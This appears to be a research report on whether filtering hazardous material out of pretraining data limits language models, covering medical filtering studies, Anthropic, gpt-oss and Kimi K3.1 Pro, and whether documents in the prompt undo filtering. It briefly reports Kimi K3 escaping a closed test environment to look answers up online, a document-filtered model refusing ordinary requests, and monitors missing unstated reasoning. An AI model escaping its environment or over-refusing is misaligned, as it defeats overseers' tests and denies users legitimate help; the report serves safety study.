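The 1.8-billion-parameter models first trained on 122,000 multiple-choice questions to learn the format. The filtered models then scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Both kinds of filter gave this result, despite the huge difference in their slowdowns. Scores can't fall much below chance, so these examinations are a poor way to compare strong filters.

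Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions. Neither kind of filter had a noticeable effect on other sciences or on the humanities.

The models also answered health questions that people often search for, and a Claude model judged the answers. Models trained with token filtering were correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. (The paper reports a factor of 10 in the text and up to 20 in a caption.) Document filtering had a milder effect. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal wrote that a cold involves "a lack of heat". The document-filtered model wrote that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. The unfiltered model described a sore throat and a runny nose.

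None of these questions came with medical reference material, so the examination scores and the slowdown reflect what training stored in the weights. They don't show whether the model that mistook a cold for cold weather could have answered correctly with a page about colds in its prompt. Rathi and Radford didn't test models of any size with reference material, though they suggest that sufficiently capable models might reverse the trend.

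### Other models and other subjects

Two other groups have since found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a model with a removable module for each sensitive subject, which a developer can switch off to get something close to a filtered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that this work shows the same trend as Rathi and Radford's.

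Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins either included or filtered out. On one standard test, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved by almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. The gap on viral proteins grew because the unfiltered model improved more, though the filtered model still improved a little.

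Glarou and Jaggi came closest to repeating the original experiment, using document and token filtering as comparisons for their own method. They also removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu and used four of the same model sizes. They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, but did not calculate a slowdown. The table shows how much higher this loss was than the unfiltered model's.

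| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filter | Biology, token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

With document filtering, the gap in medicine did not grow as models got larger. With token removal, it grew slightly for models up to 521 million parameters. The larger rise beyond that size may come from the filter, which hid 20% of tokens for the largest model and 15% for the others.

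The slowdown can grow even if the gap stays constant, because larger models need ever more compute for each further reduction in loss. In the invented table above, a gap of 0.40 means a slowdown of 10 at 10 units of compute and about 17 at 1,000. This growth is slow, and these figures make the trend for document filtering look much less dramatic than the phrase "more effective with scale" suggests.

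The results also give less support to the claim that token filtering spares biology. Token removal raised the loss on biology questions more than document filtering did, and with either filter the damage to biology was about a quarter to a third of the damage to medicine at every model size. However, the two filters weren't equally strict, and a document filter strict enough to damage medicine as much as token removal did might also have done more damage to biology.

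### When the classifier is wrong

To see how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their token classifier's labels at random and trained new models. The classifier's error rate was already 11%. If they flip 5% of the labels, the new error rate is the share of right labels that become wrong plus the share of wrong labels that stay wrong:

0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.95 = 14.9%

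Even small increases like this made filtering substantially less effective. Further errors did less additional harm, since much of the benefit had already gone.

A developer with a poor classifier can set it to remove anything that looks even slightly medical. This also removes more harmless text, but a large model can learn most of the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that, given enough training compute, stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping knowledge of other subjects, though they lowered performance on all subjects. Filtering also has to start early, since it was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

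Researchers disagree about whether larger models need better classifiers. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that they do. It cites research on data poisoning, the planting of documents in training data to change a model's behaviour, which found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for knowledge, a filter that misses one document in a hundred becomes less useful as training collections get larger. However, planting one odd behaviour may take far fewer examples than teaching medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the question as unsettled. Rathi and Radford's results suggest otherwise, since the same imperfect classifier produced larger slowdowns in larger models, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

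### Recognising medicine well enough to refuse

A developer may want a model to refuse questions about the removed subject, but a model trained without text on that subject might not recognise it.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out could still recognise medical text. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate medical tokens from others. The classifiers worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as model size increased.

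They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

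Their explanation is that a model trained with token filtering only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also limit its ability to tell unfamiliar subjects apart. Small models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, because both subjects were missing from their training. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one subject and refuse the other would probably need more than token filtering.

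### Regaining medicine through further training

One result seems to point the other way. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models further on medical articles until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size, and larger models needed less of this retraining as a share of their pretraining compute. The filtered models still needed more retraining than models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

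A share can fall because the amount needed falls or because pretraining grows. Glarou and Jaggi report the amounts in their own version of the test, so we can work out both.

| Parameters | Document filter: tokens needed | Per million pretraining tokens | Token removal: tokens needed | Per million pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 58 | 160,000 | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 27 | 180,000 | 40 |
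| 521 million | 120,000 | 12 | 180,000 | 17 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 5 | 230,000 | 11 |

The amount hardly changed with document filtering and rose somewhat with token removal, while pretraining grew ninefold. Most of the fall in the share therefore comes from the growth of pretraining. Someone trying to restore the subject would care about the amount, and by that measure the subject was about as hard to restore in larger models as in smaller ones.

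Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in their protein models, where larger models needed a larger share. They trained all their models on the same amount of data, so the share could not fall merely because pretraining grew. Restoring their largest model still took only modest computing time.

The amounts in the table are surprisingly small. Glarou and Jaggi's training steps used about 41,000 tokens each, so the models trained with document filtering caught up after about three steps, or a few dozen articles. The models apparently didn't learn medicine from so little text. When the 521-million-parameter model trained with document filtering had caught up on medical articles, its loss on the answers to medical questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before the extra training. For the one trained with token removal, the gap had narrowed only from 2.64 to 2.34.

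The models had probably learned how medical articles are written. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so it wasn't already good at predicting journal articles, and a filtered model could make up for its lack of medical knowledge by getting better at predicting the articles' ordinary phrases. This problem should affect Rathi and Radford's test less if they again counted only medical tokens, but they didn't check whether the extra training restored the ability to answer medical questions.

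In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the text's style could not help in this way because all training and test text came from Wikipedia. A model with 254 million parameters, trained without the biology articles, needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. That is hundreds of times more than in Glarou and Jaggi's test, and more than half of the biology text the filter had removed.

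## Released models trained without hazardous material

Researchers built the filtered models described so far to study filtering. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, have also removed hazardous material from a model's training, but they have published much less about the results. In August 2025 Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had the money for this kind of work but kept quiet about pretraining, for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Biderman said.

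### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind five days later. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It does not mention any released Claude model trained this way.

They first compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, given written instructions about what counts as harmful. A third used two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. The method that needed the least compute looked for names from a list.

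The researchers had no documents labeled harmful or harmless to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some by answering ordinary science questions and hazardous ones from WMDP, the set of tests that includes WMDP-Bio. They scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall as chrF does but weights them equally. Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

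Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for that. They also tried a two-step filter that used both models. Sonnet had the highest F1 score, but models trained with the two-step filter knew slightly more about the hazardous subjects than models trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that Claude's documents were too unlike real pretraining text. If so, a classifier's score on artificial documents is a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter. The researchers also read samples of the real text that their filters had flagged and found it harmful, as intended, but that check can't show what the filters missed.

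In the main experiment they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for each. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the lead over guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

Each score has a margin of error of ±0.4 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of these subjects to lose, so this experiment can't show how much the same filter would remove from a model that scored 70% without it. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of documents they removed.

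The filter did little harm to other abilities. At the chosen strictness, there was no significant drop on MMLU overall, on its chemistry and biology questions alone, or in predicting code and ordinary prose. Mathematics results were noisier, rising at some settings and falling at others. Making the filter too strict mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology.

None of these tests supplied a document about the removed subjects. Chen and colleagues leave to future work how much of the lost ability comes back with material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with abstracts.

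### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Fortune quotes the model card, in which OpenAI describes the models and their safety tests. According to the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with a filter reused from GPT-4o. The training data for at least one of its closed models had therefore been filtered the same way.

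OpenAI doesn't seem to have published scores for an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so the effect of the filter on closed-book questions is unknown.

OpenAI did publish a test that involved searching. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) examines how capable gpt-oss could become in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI trained versions of the model further on material from the hazardous subjects and taught them to use tools such as a web browser and a command line. It also let the models combine several attempts at a question. Across OpenAI's internal evaluations as a whole, these versions scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. On tests of biological risk, they did about as well as the best open-weight models of the time, or marginally better.

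These results were meant to inform a decision about release by comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already use. They are much less useful for judging the filter. The further training, browsing and repeated attempts were combined, so an overall score doesn't show what browsing added. OpenAI may also have filtered the training data for o3, since the filter dates from GPT-4o. If gpt-oss had scored far below every other model even with a browser, the filter would have seemed to still limit it. It kept up with the other open-weight models, but the extra training could explain that even if browsing added nothing.

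### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking test

The clearest comparison from a released model comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also by far the largest filtered model with a published comparison. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot introduced it in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights followed in early November.

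During this added training, the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws in software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage that usually comes between pretraining and the final training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

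Moonshot announced all this in a launch post, not a technical report. Maier notes that the post gives no information about the training data or the amount of compute. It is therefore unclear how Moonshot recognised security material or how much there was.

Each task in Moonshot's own test concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw in a controlled environment with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

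| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |

Removing the security material lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which matters if the aim is to avoid extending the frontier. But the released version still scored 48 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57-point gain made by the version trained with the material.

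This is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's diagnosis. If the improvement had come from security text and security tasks, and Moonshot had removed nearly all of both, the score should have fallen most of the way back to K3's. Either a lot of the material remained or much of the skill came from elsewhere.

An outside test supports the low starting point. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3's scores on the two tests are very close, but this is probably a coincidence because the tests are different.

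### Where the remaining skill came from

Much of the skill needed to exploit a software flaw may be ordinary programming. A model has to read a large program, follow what happens to its data, write code and find out why that code failed. Good programmers do this every day, and Moonshot deliberately kept the training that teaches it. No filter could remove this knowledge without making the model a worse programmer.

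However, K3.1 Pro's programming improved much less than its hacking. On Moonshot's test of long programming projects, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but greater reliability doesn't seem to explain the difference. Even a small gain in reliability can have a large effect on a task with many steps, as it can on CL-bench's long checklists. The programming projects have many steps too, so greater reliability should have raised that score a lot as well.

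The second possibility is that the model learned about hacking from material that Moonshot didn't remove. Some could have passed the filter, because ordinary programming data contains many bug reports and fixes that concern security without mentioning it. The model could also have learned about hacking in pretraining, since Moonshot describes removing data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, which come later. K3 could solve a third of the tasks, so it evidently knew something about the subject, and further training may have taught the model to use that knowledge better.

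Starting the filtering late could by itself explain a weak effect. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text worked far less well when it began partway through training, and Moonshot seems to have begun only after pretraining. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, but they filtered those models' data from the beginning, so the small drop in K3.1 Pro's score doesn't contradict that finding.

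Finally, K3.1 Pro may have learned what it needed during the test. The source code and the hint are reference material, as this report uses the term, and they concern the flaw that the model has to exploit. The model can also test its attempts and revise them, which talkie couldn't do with its Python. Its window of a million tokens has room for a great deal of code and many failed attempts. Because the flaws were disclosed only recently, the model probably didn't memorise them in training, but got at least the particulars from what it was given or found out for itself.

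Searching the web would be another way to find them. The published descriptions of the test don't mention web access, but it's worth ruling out. Constantin writes that in August K3 got out of the closed environment of a different test and looked up the answers online.

Moonshot's two scores can't distinguish between these explanations, which could all be partly true, because both versions of the model started from K3, kept their general programming training, and had the source code and the hint. The removal also took out both security text and security tasks, so the 9.5 points could come from lost knowledge or lost practice.

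A closed-book test of both versions would help most. If the released version knew much less about security than the other version and still came within ten points of it on the hacking test, the source code and the experimenting had probably made up for the missing knowledge. If the two knew about the same amount, the filter had failed to remove much. Anyone with enough hardware can now test the released version this way, but Moonshot hasn't released the other version.

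In the table, Kimi's scores are in the last column because the model had the source code and a hint for every task.

| Model | Subject removed | Closed-book effect | Result with documents or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experimental model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 33.7% → 30.8% on WMDP, where guessing gives 25% | *Nothing published* |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | *Nothing published* | Below o3 overall after further training that included browsing; *no unfiltered version for comparison* |
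| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack material, in mid-training and reinforcement learning | *Nothing published* | 90.5% → 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test |

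## Whether learning from context undoes filtering as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that filtering limits larger models more than smaller ones, but they think this trend could reverse. Sufficiently capable models might learn a removed subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to the context. Rathi and Radford call this "U-shaped" scaling, since filtered models would fall further behind unfiltered ones as size increases and later narrow the gap.

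A better filter would let fewer passages through, but no filter on training data can stop a user from pasting in a document. If models can learn the filtered material from context, that would be harder to deal with than passages the filter missed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot haven't published the scores that would test whether models can do this.

### The argument in five premises

Rathi and Radford give the idea only a few sentences. For documents in the context, the full argument needs something like these premises:

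1. Without documents, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.
2. Larger models learn more from a document about a subject that was missing from their training.
3. With the document, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models narrows as models grow.
4. Results from translation and short questions carry over to practical work in hazardous subjects.
5. People who would misuse a model can find the right documents, and the model helps them more than reading alone would.

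If all five are true, filtering will look better and better in closed-book tests while protecting less and less against a user who has the right documents.

### How one gap can widen while the other narrows

The table shows how the gap could widen without documents and narrow with them. All the scores are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, unfiltered | 60 | 90 |
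| Closed-book, filtered | 30 | 35 |
| *Closed-book gap* | *30* | *55* |
| Open-book, unfiltered | 65 | 92 |
| Open-book, filtered | 45 | 81 |
| *Open-book gap* | *20* | *11* |

Without documents, the filter costs the large model 55 points and the small one only 30. With documents, it costs the large model 11 points and the small one 20. A useful summary is the recovered share, the part of the closed-book gap that disappears when both models get the document:

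recovered share = 1 − open-book gap / closed-book gap

For the small model this is 1 − 20/30, or one third. For the large model it is 1 − 11/55, or four fifths.

The recovered share can mislead on its own because it can rise even while the open-book gap grows. Suppose that, from a smaller model to a larger one, the closed-book gap grew from 10 points to 50 and the open-book gap from 8 to 15. The recovered share would rise from 20% to 70%, but filtering would still lower the larger model's score by more, even with documents. The trend reverses only if the open-book gap shrinks as models grow.

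That gap can also shrink because the test is too easy. An unfiltered model that already scores 90 has little room to improve, so the filtered model will seem to catch up. The gap can also shrink when a passage confuses the unfiltered model about answers it knew, which lowers its score even if the filtered model has learned nothing. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave a Qwen model with seven billion parameters passages that contained the answers to questions it had already answered correctly, and the model then got about 42% of those questions wrong.

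A fair comparison must also give both models the same help. Maiwald and colleagues gave protein models with three billion parameters extra training on measurements from non-viral proteins. The filtered model's score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving a gap of 0.091, only about a fifth smaller than the original.

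### The gap without documents

The evidence for a widening closed-book gap is fairly good, at least up to five billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widens. When a small model gets better at predicting text on some subject, most of the improvement comes from general patterns of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so more of its improvement comes from knowledge of the subject, which a filtered model can't get.

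Roland and colleagues also gave models of every size the same small amount of extra training on the removed subjects, about half a million tokens. This restored less in larger models, which they had expected because the fixed amount was a smaller fraction of what those models had trained on. A document in the context may instead restore more in larger models, since they might learn more from the same pages.

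The trend varies in strength. With document filtering, the gap in medical knowledge stayed about level as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of closed-book scores across sizes for models nearly as large as the best current ones.

### Whether larger models learn more from a document

The Manchu experiment is the best evidence that larger models learn more from context. Larger Llama models got much more from the dictionary and examples in the prompt than smaller ones did, even when a cipher made any earlier knowledge of Manchu useless.

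Pandey tested the same thing with questions, giving each model a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question it had gotten wrong without help. A model with 360 million parameters still got none right. Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters got 10.0%, 12.8% and 14.6% right.

Those scores rise with size, but they are so low that model size can't be the only cause. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters did nearly as well as an unfiltered one when given the abstract. Their multiple-choice questions were easier than Pandey's, which required the exact wording of the answer. More lenient scoring raises the largest Qwen model's score to about 21%.

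The passages are a bigger problem because many of them probably mentioned the right name or date by coincidence and didn't answer the question. Pandey's collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia, and a passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer. Such a passage existed for 76% of the questions, but the best search method ranked one among its top 20 results for only 23%.

The benefit of size also depends on the task. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), small models with a good search tool came close to larger ones at giving answers backed by citations, but the larger models kept their lead in complex reasoning. A test whose answers are all stated in the document might therefore show no reversal, because even small filtered models would do well. If size matters, it should matter most when the model has to work something out from the text.

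*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measures how strongly models favor words just because those words appeared in the prompt. Larger models were better at resisting misleading statements but relatively worse at ignoring random words. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the models' stored knowledge, which lets them detect false statements. A filtered model has little knowledge of the removed subject, so it may accept errors in a document that an unfiltered model would catch.

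### Whether the remaining gap shrinks

No published study seems to have given filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes the same documents on a removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues ran the open-book test at one size and called for research on larger models and scaling trends. Rathi and Radford and, separately, Roland and colleagues used several sizes but no documents. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that learning from context would weaken filtering in protein models that can look up related proteins, but they didn't test any such models.

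The closest experiments are in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which tested models from 30 million to three billion parameters. The researchers kept some web text out of training and supplied it later through a search tool. For comparison, they also let models search text from their training data, which still gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models narrows only if the filtered model gains more from the documents. In the invented table, the small filtered model gains 15 points and the unfiltered one gains 5, so the gap falls by 10. If the unfiltered model instead gained 72% to 92% as much as the filtered one, a 15-point gain for the filtered model would narrow the gap by only about one to four points.

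That would count against the conjecture, but general web text is a poor test of what happens with a filtered subject. If researchers keep one article about volcanoes out of training, the model can still learn about volcanoes from other articles. A filter that removes nearly everything on a subject leaves much more for a document in the prompt to add. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, the abstracts raised the filtered model's score far more than the unfiltered model's.

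So the claim the conjecture most depends on remains untested. Larger models probably learn more from unfamiliar documents, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could stay the same if both improve equally.

### From translation to hazardous skills

A model that translates Kalamang from a book lacks very little besides knowledge of Kalamang itself. Its training covered basic grammar, grammars of other languages, and translation between many of them. A broad filter on a scientific subject would also remove the background needed to understand a specialist paper, so the paper alone might not be enough.

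Some evidence suggests that background matters, though it comes from further training, not from documents in the context. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, then tested them on facts stated in the documents and on conclusions that required combining facts. Adding textbook chapters on the prerequisites helped more with the conclusions, while adding the works that the documents cited helped more with the facts. But when they kept the total amount of text the same, adding background was not consistently better than adding more paraphrases of the documents.

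A user could also supply the background. Textbooks are usually easier to find than specialist papers, and a million-token context window can hold several. But the model would have to learn from several books at once, and the first models tested on CL-bench scored far lower as documents got longer.

How much the missing background matters also depends on how broad the filter is. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep ordinary biology, so their filtered models still had many of the prerequisites. Removing those too would make the subject harder to learn from a document, but would also make the model much less useful to scientists. Roland and colleagues warn that a harmful ability that overlaps heavily with useful ones may be impossible to separate from them by any method. A larger model might also work out some of the missing background from what remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight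 AI Model Risk Management* lists as open questions whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data and how this changes with scale.

Some practical skill may not be written down, which would make both filtered and unfiltered models less useful without making the filter more effective. A baker can feel when dough is ready, and a filtered model would learn little of that from a recipe in its prompt. But if nobody has written the skill down, an unfiltered model can't have read about it in training either.

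The objection is stronger for skills that people have written about in thousands of places, such as forum posts about what went wrong and how someone fixed it, but never collected in one place. An unfiltered model can learn these skills in training, and no single document would replace all those sources. That may be why further training taught models rare programming languages better than documentation in the prompt did.

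Models can make up for some missing practice if they can try things out. A model that runs a program and reads the error message gets feedback that no manual contains. In a physical task, the model would depend on a person to carry out each step and describe the result, so losing written accounts of experience should matter more for physical tasks than for software.

O'Brien and colleagues' objection that malicious users could read the documents themselves applies to people who can understand them. A novice may not be able to, and a model could explain unfamiliar terms, combine several papers, or point out a mistake in the novice's plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on virology papers might make a model better at helping with harmful biology tasks. Anyone can already read many such papers, so the warning makes sense only if a model can provide help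 that the papers alone do not.

If reading alone really were enough, filtering would be of little use too, because an unfiltered model wouldn't add much either. What matters is how much of the model's help the filter takes away. Suppose novices solve 20% of a set of harmless laboratory problems using papers alone, 50% using the papers and an unfiltered model, and 45% using the papers and a filtered model. The unfiltered model's help is worth 30 points and the filtered model's is worth 25, so the filter has removed one sixth of the help. If the filtered model had brought the novices only to 25%, the filter would have removed five sixths. (These figures are invented too.)

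Open-book tests supply the correct passage, but a user also has to find the right papers. An unfiltered model may know which papers matter and which have been contradicted by later work. A filtered model has to judge them with little knowledge of the subject, much like the novice. Filtering may therefore protect better in practice than these tests suggest, at least until search tools become very reliable.

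### Controlling access to documents and models

If documents can restore what a filter removed, developers can try to control which documents the model can read. O'Brien and colleagues propose limiting sensitive documents to trusted users. A developer could do this by keeping those documents in a separate database that the model can search only for those users.

This works only if the developer runs the model, and only for documents that aren't already public. Results from Maiwald and colleagues give some support for restricting data at its source. Their models learned to predict proteins from a family of viruses mainly by training on that family, and removing one family from the training data had little effect on predictions for the others. Keeping new data on a few dangerous families out of public collections could limit what models learn. But Maiwald and colleagues also note that most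 of the relevant protein data is already public.

Developers can also control which version of the model people get. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch, because filtering matters most early in training and the developer could add the removed material later with a reasonable amount of further training.

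Roland and colleagues offer another way to do this, using removable modules. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. The developer can switch on any combination of modules for each user. Training this model took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models, and it performed about as well as they did on both the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed.

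The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half the training data, and measured how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on the removed subjects. Filtered models did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, so filtering had little effect. Models with the modules switched off did only as well as an ordinary model after 60%. What a model learned from unlabelled text on a subject seems to have been stored mostly in the module that already specialised in that subject.

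Switching off a module limits what the model knows, but a user can still paste a paper into the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested these models with the missing documents in the prompt. If they learn as readily from context as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, a developer who switches off the virology module will still need to monitor what users ask for.

### Monitoring requests and reasoning

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if the trend reversed, as they conjecture it might. A model that has never studied a subject has to reason about it at length before it can do a difficult task. Developers can run classifiers on that reasoning, which contains much more evidence about what the user wants than a short request does.

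Filtering is useful even with good monitoring, because it makes dangerous requests easier to notice. An unfiltered model may be able to answer a dangerous question from memory in one sentence, which gives a monitor little to examine. A filtered model can still answer if the document is in its prompt, but it probably also needs several paragraphs of reasoning, so the monitor has more to examine.

The advantage could shrink as models improve, because they may need fewer written steps to use a document, and the reasoning they write may leave out some of what led to the answer. Monitoring also produces false alarms, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning harm could supply the same paper. Rathi and Radford's reply doesn't help with open-weight models, because developers can't monitor how those models are used.

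This reply would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could choose a harmless subject, such as medicine, and filter it out of one model's training data but not another's. They could then give both models the same requests on that subject and count how many of each model's answers a monitor catches at the same false alarm rate. If the monitor caught no more of the filtered model's answers, the reply would be much weaker.

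### An open-book test at several sizes

Testing the conjecture itself would require a similar experiment with pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at four or five sizes. Medicine would again be a suitable subject. Each model would answer the same questions without a document, with an irrelevant document, and with the right one. The irrelevant document would show how much a longer prompt by itself confuses the models.

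The test should include some questions whose answers are stated in the document and others whose answers have to be inferred from it. If the open-book gap shrank with model size only for the stated answers, larger filtered models would have become better at looking things up but not much better at learning the subject. Tasks that need several documents would be closer to real use, and a comparison group of people working from the same documents would show how much the models add.

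Asking 1,000 questions at each model size, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test, would be enough to detect a fall in the open-book gap from 20 points to 11, since chance would typically move the gap by about two points. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty, so at least some sizes would need repeated runs.

Training the models would be the main expense. Rathi and Radford tried their medical examinations on models below 1.8 billion parameters and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the results to be informative. Their largest model would therefore be about the smallest worth including, and they recommend going beyond seven billion parameters. A developer that already trains filtered models could do this more cheaply than anyone else by keeping an unfiltered copy at each size and running both kinds of test before release.
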